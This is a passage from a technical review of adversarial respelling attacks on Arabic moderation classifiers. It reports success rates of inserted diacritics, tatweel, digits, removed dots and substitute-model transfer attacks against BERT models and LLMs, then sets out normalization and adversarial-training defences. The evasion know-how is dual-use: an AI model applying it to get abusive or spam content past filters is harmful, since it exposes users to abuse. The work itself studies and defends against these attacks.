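| One task, added data | Unaltered | 86 | 92 |
| Both tasks, added data | Unaltered | 88 | 93 |
| Both tasks, added data | Altered | 74 | 87 |
| Adversarial training | Altered | 78 | 88 |
| Adversarial training and input repair | Altered | 81 | 90 |
| Adversarial training | Unaltered | 86 | 92 |

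The attack lowered scores by 14 points on hate speech and six on offensive language. The hate-speech score is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, and the F1 score for hateful posts probably fell by more than 14 points. When harmless posts are the great majority, their F1 score tends to stay high even under attack. If it barely moved here, the F1 score for hateful posts must have fallen by nearly 28 points.

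Back-translation caused 43% of the errors on hate speech, more than twice its share of the altered posts, and inserted spaces caused 24%. But a translation program may soften an insult or fail to recognize a dialect word, so the new post may no longer be hateful. Alshahrani and Aksoy do not report having readers check for this. For offensive language, inserted spaces (26%) and deleted letters (23%) caused the most errors, and readers can usually still recognize the insult after these edits.

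### What retraining and repair recovered

Alshahrani and Aksoy retrained the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and altered posts. This recovered four of the 14 points lost on hate speech and one of the six lost on offensive language. They then added two repairs that run before classification. One joins separated letters, so و ق ح becomes وقح again. The other replaces a digit inside a word with the letter it stands for.

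Together, retraining and repair recovered half of the loss on each task. The retrained classifier scored two points lower on unaltered hate speech and one point lower on unaltered offensive language. It then correctly labelled more than 80% of the posts it had previously got wrong because of inserted spaces, and 75% to 80% of those it had got wrong because of replaced letters. Deletions and swaps remained harder to correct, since no simple rule can identify which letter is missing or out of place.

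Cleaning can also make a digit attack worse. The team's usual cleaning step deletes all numbers, which would turn 7يوان into يوان and remove the evidence that the first letter was ح. For the retraining, they kept digits and diacritics in the altered posts. They don't say whether the unprotected classifier received the altered posts before or after cleaning, so part of its drop in performance may come from the deletion of digits.

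### Offensive posts in Moroccan Arabic

*Investigating Offensive Language Detection in a Low-Resource Setting with a Robustness Perspective* (Abdellaoui, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2024) collected about 20,000 Twitter and YouTube posts in Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, which people write in both Arabic and Latin letters. It trained several BERT-type models to detect offensive posts, and the best reached an F1 of 85%. It then attacked that model without access to its internal parameters. Putting full stops between the letters of a word worked best, fooling the classifier 29% of the time. Spaces between letters succeeded 24% of the time, random characters 18%, a single changed letter 17%, deleted spaces between words 16% and repeated vowels 13%.

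In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Building Robust Offensive Language Detection*, Ouali, Raisi and colleagues (2026) repeated these attacks on large language models. They combined Abdellaoui and colleagues' posts with another Moroccan collection and fine-tuned 15 models. They attacked the best four: AtlasChat, which is adapted to Darija; ArabianGPT and Falcon Arabic, which are Arabic-centred; and GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model from July 2024. Most of the attacks altered two words per post, but one kept the original text and added a neutral sentence at the end.

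The following success rates are in per cent. The team retrained only ArabianGPT and GPT-4o Mini on altered posts.

| Change | AtlasChat | Falcon Arabic | ArabianGPT | ArabianGPT, retrained | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4o Mini, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence added | 18.4 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| Spaces between letters | 23.2 | 18.7 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| Full stops between letters | 22.7 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 9.8 |
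| Spaces between words deleted | 18.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Letters replaced by keyboard neighbours | 22.3 | 17.9 | 19.6 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 13.1 |
| Random characters | 19.3 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Vowels repeated | 19.7 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 8.2 |

These rates overstate the attacks' effect because they seem to include errors the models would have made anyway. Adding a neutral sentence was counted as successful against GPT-4o Mini 11.6% of the time, but the model had already mislabelled about 12% of the unaltered posts, and its F1 stayed at 88% under the attack. AtlasChat's rates have the same problem, since its ordinary error rate was 18%. With those errors subtracted, inserting spaces or full stops between letters added only about two percentage points of error for GPT-4o Mini and five for AtlasChat. Replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours added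 about nine points for GPT-4o Mini, probably because it removes information, whereas spaces and full stops leave every letter in place.

A moderation test needs both error rates because models with similar F1 scores can make different errors. With spaces between letters, AtlasChat and ArabianGPT had F1 scores of 78% and 77%, but AtlasChat missed 14% of the offensive posts and ArabianGPT missed 30%. Their precision figures imply that, with equal numbers of offensive and harmless posts, AtlasChat wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless ones and ArabianGPT about 11%. The inserted spaces lowered AtlasChat's miss rate from 16% to 14% but raised its false-alarm rate from about 21% to 35%. Against AtlasChat, an evader would therefore gain nothing on average from this edit, but ordinary users who spaced out their letters would have more harmless posts flagged.

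An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can train a substitute for it. Ouali and colleagues trained DarijaBERT, a smaller Moroccan Arabic model, on the same posts as the four larger models. They used DarijaBERT's internal calculations to choose the most damaging edits, then tried those edits on the larger models. An inserted letter fooled DarijaBERT 44% of the time and the other models between 22% and 30% of the time. The attack threatens deployed systems because it requires no queries to the target, although a real attacker would not have the platform's own training posts.

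Rewriting the whole post caused more misses than changing letters did. AtlasChat's miss rate rose to 48%, and GPT-4o Mini's rose from 12% to 41%. Some rewrites may have softened the offence. In one printed example, "this man is not well-mannered and doesn't respect people" becomes a remark that the person's behaviour shows a lack of respect. But Falcon Arabic missed only 21% of the rewritten offensive posts, about as many as before, so most must still have been recognizable as offensive.

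Two Moroccan readers rated whether the altered posts kept their meaning, giving 0 if it was lost, 1 if it was slightly distorted and 2 if it was intact. Ouali and colleagues report combined scores between 0.81 and 0.98 for the edits in the table and treat these as high. But their printed formula adds the two ratings and divides by three, so a perfect score would be 1.33, and the reported scores would correspond to average ratings between 1.2 and 1.5 out of 2. Unless the formula is a misprint, the edits distorted a fair number of posts.

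The labels were uncertain even without an attack. The two collections defined offensive language differently, so the team relabelled Abdellaoui and colleagues' posts with help from a language model and native speakers. This changed the labels of 1,024 of the 14,114 posts (7%), mostly from harmless to offensive because the new rules also covered implied contempt. Many of the spelling attacks changed a smaller share of labels.

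Retraining raised the F1 of GPT-4o Mini from 88% to 91% and that of ArabianGPT from 80% to 89%. The average success rate of the seven attacks in the table fell from 14.5% to 9.6% against GPT-4o Mini and from 15.5% to 11.2% against ArabianGPT. Ouali and colleagues also report much larger improvements, such as 84 points for the added sentence, but these are a poorer guide than the before-and-after figures for the same model because they compare the retrained model with other teams' results on different models.

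### Spam filters

A spammer can send thousands of copies of a message, each with a different spelling, and profits even if only a few arrive. But the reader must trust the message enough to follow its link, so it can't look too strange.

Al-Ajmi, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Arabic Spam Classifiers*, tested eight black-box attacks on a classifier that labelled 99.4% of unaltered messages correctly. Alajmi and colleagues later took their method of inserting diacritics into tweets from this work. The results for spam were similar:

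| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Added diacritics | Accuracy fell by up to 95% |
| Two words changed, chosen with SHAP | Accuracy fell by 23% on average |
| Paraphrase | Accuracy fell by 77.4% |
| Combined changes, first version | Accuracy fell to 8.3% |
| Combined changes, second version | Accuracy fell to 0.9% |

The classifier's near-perfect score on ordinary messages did not reveal its weakness. As with the tweets, deleting the added marks would undo the diacritics attack if the original messages had none, but it would not undo the combined attacks if they also change words.

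A filter could instead treat many diacritics as a sign of spam, since ordinary advertisements rarely have them. But Quran verses, poems and children's texts also have many diacritics, so the filter might block them. Deleting the marks before classification avoids these false alarms.

Deleting diacritics would merge غِلّ ("latent enmity") and غُلّ ("shackles"), a pair mentioned in the survey of Arabic hate-speech research, but most users omit the marks anyway.

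### How and why users respell their posts

In *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) studied moderation in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit. Elswah surveyed 111 users, held five online group discussions and interviewed 14 people, including content moderators and current or former employees of Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X.

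Participants said that to avoid removal they upload unrelated material along with a post, replace letters with numbers, omit the dots on letters as users did in 2021, or use symbols such as a watermelon for the Palestinian flag. Others avoid certain words.

One of Elswah's examples is the greeting جمعة مباركة ("blessed Friday"), which a user may write as حـــــمـــــعـه مـــــٮـــــارکـــــه. Elswah describes this as removing the dots and inserting spaces, but the stretched parts are tatweel characters. The phrase also uses a Persian ک and has ه in place of ة. Deleting the tatweels and replacing the Persian letter with Arabic ك gives حمعه مٮاركه, in which ج and ب still lack their dots. Real users combine edits that most experiments test separately, and a system that undoes only some of them may still fail to recognize the words.

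People first used digits as letters in Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic with Latin letters and numbers. It uses 3 for ع and 7 for ح, as in *mar7ba* ("welcome"). Users also put these digits into words in Arabic script. In Iraqi posts, for example, عيب ("shame") may appear as 3يب.

Converting digits back into letters requires knowing local habits. Iraqi users often write 9 for ص, while Alshahrani and Aksoy's list maps it to و. A conversion table made for one group of users can therefore restore the wrong letter in another group's posts. Digits aren't proof of evasion, because many people use them out of habit in private messages.

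The text often doesn't show why someone changed the spelling. A person may write 7يوان to call someone an animal without triggering the filter, or may leave the dots out of a political post because they expect that the platform would otherwise remove it, even though it breaks no rule. In Elswah's survey of 111 people, about 41% had had content removed or restricted, and most of these believed the reason was political. More than 62% were worried about future removals. The survey is too small to give reliable figures for the whole region, and participants may be wrong about why a platform removed their posts.

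Content creators complained that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). Many Arabic speakers use the phrase in prayer or to express joy, but it also occurs in terrorist material. A researcher at a social-media company suggested to Elswah that nobody on the development team had known enough about the phrase to prevent the mistake.

The same users also want platforms to remove more abuse. About three-quarters of those surveyed had reported content, and around half of them were dissatisfied with the response. Some users organized mass reporting of particular posts or accounts. This can get harassment removed when a platform has overlooked it, but it can also be used against lawful speech.

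Attack success rates count only posts that the classifier labelled correctly at first, so they leave out people who respell a post to prevent a wrongful removal. If the classifier wrongly flags a lawful post and a respelling changes the label to "harmless", the respelling has corrected an error. A defence that undoes the respelling restores that error. Moderation systems therefore need fewer false alarms on ordinary spelling as well as better protection against altered spelling.

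### What is known about deployed systems

No published experiment has measured how often respelled Arabic posts get past a major platform's current filters. Elswah's interviews from March to May 2024 give some information about how the platforms worked then.

Automated systems examined posts first. Facebook, for example, used a tool that scored each post on how likely it was to break the rules on terrorism. When its confidence was high, the tool could remove the post or reduce its visibility without human review. It passed doubtful posts to human moderators, who reviewed those with high scores first. TikTok moderators told Elswah that only humans reviewed content from users with hundreds of thousands of followers.

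When a platform uses more than one score threshold, changing the classifier's label is not always enough to evade moderation. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to a moderator. A respelling that lowers a post's score from 0.97 to 0.70 prevents automatic removal, but a moderator will still read it. Only a score below 0.60 avoids both removal and review. A test that counts label changes at 0.50 would therefore give the wrong evasion rate for this platform.

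A respelled dialect insult might get past human moderators as well as the classifier. Human review should be a strong defence, because the altered posts are meant for human readers, but moderators had little time and often didn't know the dialect well enough. One TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each. Moderators also received content from Arab countries whose dialects they didn't know well, and several said that this led to errors.

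Meta kept a list of slurs for each country and updated it frequently, while TikTok had lists for different parts of the Arab world. Such lists are easy to understand and to correct, but like other keyword filters, they can miss respelled words.

Platforms also retrain their classifiers on new posts, so a respelling may stop working once it becomes popular. A researcher who had worked at a technology company told Elswah that users must keep inventing new spellings because the models learn the old ones.

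Reducing a post's visibility instead of deleting it makes it harder to find a spelling that evades the classifier. When a platform deletes a post, its author learns that the attempt failed. If the platform only hides the post from searches or shows it to fewer people, the author may not notice and can't easily compare spellings. For example, TikTok moderators could mark a video as "hard to find". This approach also leaves people with lawful posts unaware of a decision they might want to appeal.

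## Normalizing Arabic text before classification

Hiding moderation decisions slows an evader's search for a spelling that gets past the classifier, while orthographic normalization can stop some of those spellings from working. The simplest step is to delete added diacritics. A full procedure also handles tatweel, presentation forms, invisible joiners, look-alike letters and long runs of one letter.

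### The guarantee and its price

Let *N* be the normalization function and *f* the classifier that receives its output. If an altered text *x′* has the same normal form as its original *x*, the classifier must give both the same label:

if *N*(*x′*) = *N*(*x*), then *f*(*N*(*x′*)) = *f*(*N*(*x*))

This is because *f* receives identical characters both times. The guarantee holds for any deterministic classifier, covers any number of edits and attempts, and requires no training.

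Normalization guarantees that a text gets the same label before and after these edits, but that label may be wrong. If *x* is a poem with diacritics, *N*(*x*) is the stripped poem, and both get whatever label the classifier gives *N*(*x*). Accuracy under these edits therefore equals accuracy on normalized ordinary text, which a tester can measure without running an attack.

The price is that words with the same normal form become indistinguishable in spelling, so only the context can separate them:

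| Step | One word | Another word | Shared form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting diacritics | مَدْرَسَة ("school") | مُدَرِّسَة ("female teacher") | مدرسة |
| Merging forms of alif | آثار ("antiquities") | أثار ("he provoked") | اثار |
| Merging ى with ي | مبنى ("building") | مبني ("built") | مبني |
| Merging ة with ه | صورة ("a picture") | صوره ("his pictures") | صوره |

Some normalization steps have almost no downside. Converting presentation forms and deleting invisible joiners only remove different encodings of the same word, so they merge no distinct Arabic words. Deleting tatweel affects a few fixed spellings such as هـ, and deleting diacritics changes few everyday posts because most have none. Merging letter-form variants, however, rewrites many ordinary words in nearly every post.

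Whether such a step is worthwhile depends on how many posts contain the edits it undoes. Let *A*₀ be the accuracy on ordinary posts without the step, *A*₁ the accuracy on altered posts without it, and *A*ₙ the accuracy with it. If altered posts are otherwise no harder to classify, the step raises overall accuracy when their share *q* satisfies

*q* > (*A*₀ − *A*ₙ) / (*A*₀ − *A*₁)

For example, if merging letters lowers accuracy on unedited posts from 94% to 93% but raises it on edited posts from 74% to 93%, it improves overall accuracy when more than 5% of posts are edited.

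### The procedure in order

The order matters because one step can produce characters that another has to remove.

1. **Apply NFKC.** This Unicode procedure replaces presentation forms with base letters and joins a separate hamza mark to its alif. It comes first because some presentation forms expand into tatweel plus a diacritic. U+FE77, for instance, becomes a tatweel and a fatha. If the program had already deleted tatweels, NFKC would put a new one into the text.
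2. **Delete invisible characters**, such as the zero width joiner and non-joiner and the marks that control text direction. Replacing them with spaces would split words. A joiner between an alif and a hamza mark prevents NFKC from combining the two, so the program should apply NFKC again after this step.
3. **Delete tatweel.** NFKC leaves it in place. *Open Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Classical and Modern Standard Arabic* (2025) accordingly lists its removal as a separate step after NFKC.
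4. **Delete diacritics**, including dagger alif and the additional marks in Quran editions.
5. **Replace look-alike letters.** A table maps Persian ک to ك, Persian ی to ي, and alif wasla (ٱ) to ا. At the end of a word, ی may stand for either ي or ى, so a table can't always choose correctly unless step 7 merges the two.
6. **Shorten runs of three or more identical letters to one.** This has to follow the earlier steps because an attacker can hide a run by putting tatweels between the letters or by alternating ي with ی.
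7. **Optionally merge letter-form variants**: أ, إ and آ become ا, ى becomes ي, and ة becomes ه. Merging can create new runs, as when أاا becomes ااا, so step 6 should run again afterwards.

A simple check is to normalize a text twice. If the second pass changes anything, one step has produced work for an earlier one.

Step 4 needs an exact list of characters. *Linking Hadith Narrator Identities Across Heterogeneous Arabic Biographical Databases* (2026) reports that an early version of its program for matching people's names across historical records deleted everything from U+0610 to U+064A. That range includes every Arabic letter as well as some marks, so every name became empty and every record matched every other. Such a function satisfies the guarantee, since it gives all texts the same normal form, but it leaves nothing to classify. The corrected version deletes U+064B to U+065F and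 a few separate code points.

*Arab Voices* (2026), a study of speech recognition, applies NFKD, which splits letters from their marks, and then deletes all combining marks. This removes the hamza from ئ and ؤ as well as from alif, so سئل ("he was asked") becomes سيل ("flood"). With NFKC, ئ remains a single character, so deleting diacritics leaves it unchanged. *SHAMS* (2026), a pronunciation benchmark for Levantine Arabic, merges the forms of alif but deliberately keeps the other hamza letters.

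A system that keeps diacritics must skip step 4 and put shadda and vowel marks in a consistent order. *Lemmatization as a Classification Task* (2025) puts shadda first throughout its data. NFKC puts it after the vowel mark, so a program that uses the shadda-first order must reorder the marks after applying NFKC.

### The running example, step by step

All seven steps leave the sentence هذا كتاب جميل ("this is a beautiful book") unchanged, so an altered version is harmless if the procedure turns it back into exactly this sentence.

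| Change | Altered text | Steps that act on it | Original restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters as presentation forms | ﻫﺬﺍ ﻛﺘﺎﺏ ﺟﻤﻴﻞ | 1 | Yes |
| U+FE77 inserted after ك | هذا كﹷتاب جميل | 1, 3 and 4 | Yes |
| Zero width joiner after ج | Looks like the original | 2 | Yes |
| Tatweel | هذا كتـــاب جميـــل | 3 | Yes |
| All diacritics | هَٰذَا كِتَابٌ جَمِيلٌ | 4 | Yes |
| Persian ک and ی | هذا کتاب جمیل | 5 | Yes |
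| Four ي in a row | هذا كتاب جمييييل | 6 | Yes |
| Four ي with tatweels between them | هذا كتاب جميـيـيـيل | 3 and 6 | Yes |
| ى in place of ي | هذا كتاب جمىل | 7 | Yes, if step 7 is on |
| Two ي in a row | هذا كتاب جمييل | None | No |
| Extra alif | هاذا كتاب جميل | None | No |
| Dots moved | هذا كباب جميل | None | No |
| Dots removed | هدا كٮاٮ حمٮل | None | No |

Replacing ى with ي restores جمىل to جميل, but it would turn كىاى, which imitates كتاب written without dots, into the non-word كياي. Unicode NFKC normalization leaves the dotless letter ٮ unchanged.

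Normalization keeps the doubled ي because many correct words contain double letters. Even the rule for longer runs can produce the wrong word, since it turns a stretched المملكة ("the kingdom") into الملكة ("the queen"). Checking the one-letter and two-letter versions against a word list would not show which was meant, because both are real words.

### What common tools do by default

None of the common Arabic tools carries out the whole procedure by default:

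| Step | AraBERT's cleaning function | CAMeL Tools' *camel_tools.utils.normalize* |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | No | Default setting of its Unicode function |
| Invisible characters | Replaces them with spaces | No function |
| Tatweel | Deletes it | No function |
| Diacritics | Deletes eight | No function; a separate tool deletes them |
| Persian look-alikes | Replaces them with spaces | No function |
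| Repeated letters | Shortens runs of three or more to two | No function |
| Letter-form variants | No | Three functions: alif, ى to ي, and ة to ه |

CAMeL Tools is a software library for Arabic. Programmers have to call each of its functions separately, so saying that a system "uses CAMeL Tools" does not show which spellings the system merges. According to the documentation page *camel_arclean*, the library's cleaning command converts extended Arabic letters to basic ones and deletes characters outside Arabic, ASCII and Latin-1. It therefore deletes emoji, which a sentiment classifier may need. The page describes conversion only for presentation forms that stand for one character, so a tester should check ligatures such as the single code point for لا.

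AraBERT's function lacks NFKC, and this has worse effects than leaving presentation forms as they are. The code on Hugging Face puts spaces around any character outside the ordinary letters and digits. It then replaces characters missing from a longer list with a space. For the widely used version 0.2 of the model, the code should produce the following results:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| The running example in presentation forms | An empty text |
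| کتاب with Persian ک | تاب ("he repented") |
| جميل with a joiner after ج | ج and ميل |
| أجمل ("most beautiful"), with hamza as a separate mark | ا, a loose hamza and جمل ("camel") |
| 7يوان, a disguised حيوان ("animal") | 7 and يوان |

Every input except the last looks normal to a reader. Without the cleaning function, the joiner would have been harmless, because the BERT tokenizer deletes it. Running steps 1, 2 and 5 before AraBERT's function prevents the first four results. The last needs a rule for digits, which must also run before the function separates the digits from the letters.

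Farasa splits words and should not count as a normalizer. *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) used it to tokenize tweets and listed merging letters and deleting diacritics and tatweel as further steps. Cleaning the text before splitting it, as AraBERT's code does, is safer against attacks because a word splitter works best on words it can recognize.

The Arabic normalizer in the Lucene.NET search library has a more aggressive default. According to its documentation, *Class ArabicNormalizer*, it deletes diacritics and tatweel and merges all three groups of letter-form variants. This suits a search engine, where a user who types قصه should find pages that contain قصة, but a classifier also has to assign the right label to the merged word.

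### Effects on ordinary text

The most detailed measurements for moderation come from an older kind of classifier. For *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection*, the researcher trained a support vector machine, a method that separates two classes with a linear boundary, on 7,000 tweets. It counted groups of two to five characters instead of using a pre-trained network. The results on 1,000 other tweets, in per cent, were as follows:

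| Preparation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 76 | 79 | 89 |
| Letter-form variants merged, long runs shortened | 85 | 81 | 83 | 90 |
| Some dialect nouns changed to MSA | 85 | 80 | 82 | 90 |
| Animal names replaced with "animal" | 84 | 80 | 82 | 90 |
| Emoji replaced with words | 83 | 78 | 80 | 89 |
| General cleaning and hashtags | 82 | 76 | 79 | 89 |

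Merging letters helped most, probably because the model had only 7,000 tweets in which to count character groups, and merging combines the counts for different spellings. The gain was small, at about ten more correct labels in 1,000. General cleaning left F1 unchanged, but it removed numbers, punctuation and common words as well as diacritics and tatweel, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of deleting those marks.

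The same work reports that combining all the useful steps raised F1 for hate speech from 67% to 95%, while accuracy fell from 96% to 95%. This comparison is misleading because the two results come from different test sets and seem to use different averages. In the second result, recall equals accuracy, as it must when classes are weighted by size. In the first, recall is 63% and accuracy is 96%, which suggests that both classes had equal weight. The difference in averaging could account for most of the apparent gain in F1.

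Normalization helps pre-trained models less, since they have already been trained on many spellings. Preprocessing improves traditional classifiers of Arabic offensive language but not those based on BERT. The effect is also small for large language models that grade essays. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and AceGPT with and without cleaning the text. Cleaning raised agreement with human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, by 0.02 for Llama 2 and 0.01 for AceGPT. The gains were this small even though the cleaning also reduced words to their stems, which is a drastic simplification.

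Merging letters can harm a model that learned to distinguish them. Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, tested three ready-made models that search for classical poems by comparing vectors. The figures give the percentage of 258 searches in which the right poem was among the first five results:

| Model | Original text | Diacritics and tatweel deleted | Letter-form variants merged too |
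|---|---|---|---|
| jina-v3 | 17.8 | 52.3 | 43.4 |
| gte | 2.3 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| LaBSE | 9.3 | 36.8 | 33.3 |

Deleting the marks helped a great deal because the poems were diacritized and, as Zouak and colleagues explain, the models' vocabularies were not. Merging letters then reduced jina-v3's successful searches by about 23 but gte's by only five. This last setting also deleted non-Arabic characters, so merging may not account for the entire drop. Gte improved on a stricter measure, ranking the right poem first in 31.8% of searches, up from 25.6%. The effect of merging therefore varies with the model and the measure, and searching poetry is not the same task as classifying posts.

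Kashirskiy and colleagues found that normalization can hurt language modelling too. Their full normalization reduced the number of pieces per word by 8 to 9%, which reduces the computation needed to process text. But when they adapted a small Qwen3 model to Arabic, its prediction loss (lower is better) was 2.43 with the forms of alif kept apart and 3.03 with them merged. Loss per piece is hard to compare between tokenizers because longer pieces are harder to predict, but the change in piece length alone is too small to explain a 25% difference. The original model had learned words with their hamzas, so merging the spellings may have made some of that knowledge harder to use. The team did not test classification.

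For sentiment and hate speech, no published experiment appears to measure each of the seven steps on ordinary posts with a current Arabic model. A developer can measure a step by training one classifier on original text and another on normalized text, then testing each on both kinds of text. Comparing the four results separates the accuracy lost because normalization merges words from the accuracy lost because the text in training and use doesn't match.

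### Mismatched cleaning

Models expect different kinds of cleaning. Alyami, Jamal and Alhothali (2025), in *Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training for Arabic Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compiled the steps for three models before training them further on reviews:

| Model | Unicode normalization | Diacritics | Tatweel | Repeated letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMeLBERT-MSA | Yes | Not listed | Deleted | Not listed |
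| QARiB | Not listed | Deleted | Not listed | At most two |
| MARBERTv2 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The team had already deleted diacritics and tatweel from all the data, so the table lists only what each model's own preprocessing adds. CAMeLBERT-MSA's preprocessing reduced the number of distinct reviews in a hotel review collection from 400,101 to 399,839, presumably because 262 became empty or identical to others. Whole reviews rarely become identical, even when many of their words do.

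If a team merges letters only after training, a classifier that learned from مدرسة ("school") receives مدرسه instead. The guarantee of equal labels still holds, but more of those labels may be wrong. Fine-tuning on normalized text reduces the mismatch, although the network and its tokenizer were originally trained on the unmerged spelling.

The direction of merging can matter. Most tools turn ى into ي, but printed examples in *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection* contain حىوان for حيوان ("animal"), as if ي had been turned into ى. This makes no difference to a classifier trained from scratch on such text. For a pre-trained model, it would replace one of the most common Arabic letters with a character that is unfamiliar in the middle of words.

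*SHAMS* avoids one form of mismatch by normalizing its data in advance and applying the same steps to the output of the speech systems it evaluates. A moderation system's training program and live service should likewise call the same version of one normalization function.

### Scripture, poems and names

Quran text needs more than a general rule for deleting marks. QuranTree.jl's documentation page *CAMeL Tools* compares two libraries on the opening phrase of the Quran. Only one library deletes the dagger alif in الرحمٰن ("the Merciful"), and both leave alif wasla at the start of words.

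Deleting dagger alif turns الرحمٰن into its everyday spelling, الرحمن. But removing the diacritics from the Quranic رَزَقْنَٰهُمْ ("we provided for them") gives رزقنهم instead of the everyday رزقناهم. Replacing dagger alif with an ordinary alif would correct this word, but it would misspell the first as الرحمان and turn هَٰذَا, normally written هذا, into هاذا. Handling all these cases requires a word list or a table that pairs Quranic with modern spellings.

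The results on poetry suggest that a model without diacritics in its vocabulary should receive stripped text even when the marks matter to readers. The system should therefore normalize a copy of the post and leave the original unchanged. A task that depends on vowels, such as identifying a poem's metre, needs a model trained on diacritized text. In CAMeL Tools' *camel_dediac*, a marker in front of a word exempts it from diacritic removal. On a public platform, only the operator should be able to add that marker, since an attacker could use it to protect inserted diacritics.

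Spelling correctors can restore distinctions that fixed tables erase by merging letters. QCRI's *arabic normalizer*, for example, uses a program that analyses word structure to choose the correct form of alif, ya and ta marbuta. According to its documentation, its mistakes are rare and fairly consistent. Consistent mistakes do little harm in evaluating translations, its intended use, because they affect both texts being compared. However, an attacker can search for inputs that trigger these rare mistakes. A corrector that uses context may also correct *x* and *x′* differently, so each pair must be tested for the equality that the guarantee requires.

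Names are especially vulnerable because they often look like misspellings of more common words, and most of the errors that dot restoration introduces are also in names. Replacing words with their category can corrupt names too. The offensive-language system that replaced words for animals with "animal" used a list of 335 entries to catch insults such as "dog". If such a list includes أسد ("lion") or فهد ("cheetah"), the system will also replace the personal names Asad or Fahd with "animal".

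### Edits that normalization leaves or makes worse

A strong normalizer changes which edit an attacker will choose. In the experiment by Alajmi and colleagues, deleting diacritics would undo the diacritics attack on AraBERT, but the model's accuracy with swapped letters would remain at 0%, so an attacker who can choose between the two will swap letters. Normalization helps more against people who cannot see the classifier's output and use a familiar trick such as tatweel.

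Removing letter dots from every text would extend the guarantee to many letter substitutions, but it would also merge far more words. Dialect conversion can undo some sound-based misspellings, but it introduces its own errors. Neither method helps when someone deletes a letter or switches two adjacent letters, because this changes the sequence of basic letter shapes.

Cleaning can also help an attacker. *Arabic Hate Speech Identification and Masking in Social Media* (2025) describes a pipeline that removes every word containing a non-Arabic character. Someone could therefore write an insult with one Latin letter or digit, and the pipeline would delete the whole word before classification, though readers would still understand it. Keeping such words, or replacing them with a "mixed characters" marker, would at least preserve evidence that a word was there.

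Other repairs add useful information, such as missing word boundaries. *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* separates words that people commonly run together, so ياكلب ("O dog") becomes يا كلب. This restores deleted spaces only in known phrases, so the list of phrases has to grow as writers find new combinations.

### Recording what changed

Normalization discards evidence of emphasis, decoration or an attempt to evade a filter. A system can preserve this evidence by storing the raw text and counting the characters that each step changed. Separate counts are more useful than a total because some changes are more suspicious than others. Six tatweels may be decoration, and many diacritics may mean that the post quotes a poem, but a joiner between letters that already join has no ordinary purpose. Presentation forms are more ambiguous because people may have copied them from an old document.

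Using such a count as an input to the classifier weakens the guarantee, since *x* and *x′* then differ in one respect. A one-sided version is still possible. Let *g*(*N*(*x*)) be the score for harmful content, *c*(*x*) the number of changed characters divided by the length of the normalized text, and *w* a weight that is not negative:

*S*(*x*) = *g*(*N*(*x*)) + *w* · *c*(*x*)

Edits that *N* undoes cannot lower *S* below *g*(*N*(*x*)), so an evader cannot use them to make a post look safer than its plain spelling. But they can raise the score of a harmless post. Suppose a greeting scores 0.55, the threshold is 0.60 and *w* is 0.2. If the greeting has 13 characters and its writer adds six tatweels, *c* is 0.46 and the score rises to 0.64, so the platform would remove the greeting because of its tatweels.

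It is therefore safer to let the normalized text decide the label and use the counts only to choose posts for human review. The counts could also alert a platform to a new trick, for example if the number of posts with joiners inside words suddenly rises.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether counting the changes made by normalization improves an Arabic classifier. The closest evidence is from Inoue and colleagues, who found that language models often did better with writers' own diacritics than without them, so the marks carry some usable information. However, their texts contained no attacks. A direct test would compare three systems on the same mixture of ordinary, decorated and deliberately altered posts: one that uses normalized text alone, one that adds the counts to the score, and one that uses the counts only for review. It would have to report false alarms separately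 for poems, Quran quotations and decorated greetings, where the counts are most likely to mislead.

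## Training and redesigning models for altered text

كباب can be the word for "kebab" or a respelling of كتاب ("book"), and no normalization rule can distinguish the two. The classifier itself has to handle dot swaps like this, as well as deleted or exchanged letters. A developer can train it on altered text or choose a model that divides text into different units.

### How adversarial training works

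Adversarial training gives a model perturbed texts together with their original labels. For an Arabic classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the test texts aside before altering anything, so that no copy of a test text ends up in the training data.
2. Make altered copies of the training texts. From هذا كتاب جميل ("this is a beautiful book"), swapping a dot gives هذا كباب جميل, and deleting a letter gives هذا كتاب جمل, which ends in the word for "camel".
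3. Normalize the copies as the live system would. Edits that disappear here, such as tatweel, need no training.
4. Keep the original labels, but discard copies that readers would label differently.
5. Mix the copies with ordinary texts and retrain the model.
6. Test the model on ordinary texts, on new texts with the same kinds of edit, and on a kind of edit left out of training.

The retraining minimizes a weighted sum of two average errors:

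(1 − α) · average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α · average of *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*)

Here *L* is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label *y* a lower probability, and α is the weight of the altered texts. For each text, a stricter version searches for the altered copy with the highest penalty and repeats the search as the model changes, which takes much more computation. Alajmi and colleagues describe A2T, a method that needs less computation and uses the model's gradients to find damaging word changes.

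Testing on the edits left out of training in step 6 shows whether the model can handle misspellings in general or only the kinds it was trained on. A tester can train on dot swaps and deleted letters, test on exchanged letters, and then repeat the process with each of the other two kinds left out. The tester should also run new attacks on the retrained model, because an attacker will look for its new weak points.

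### What retraining recovered

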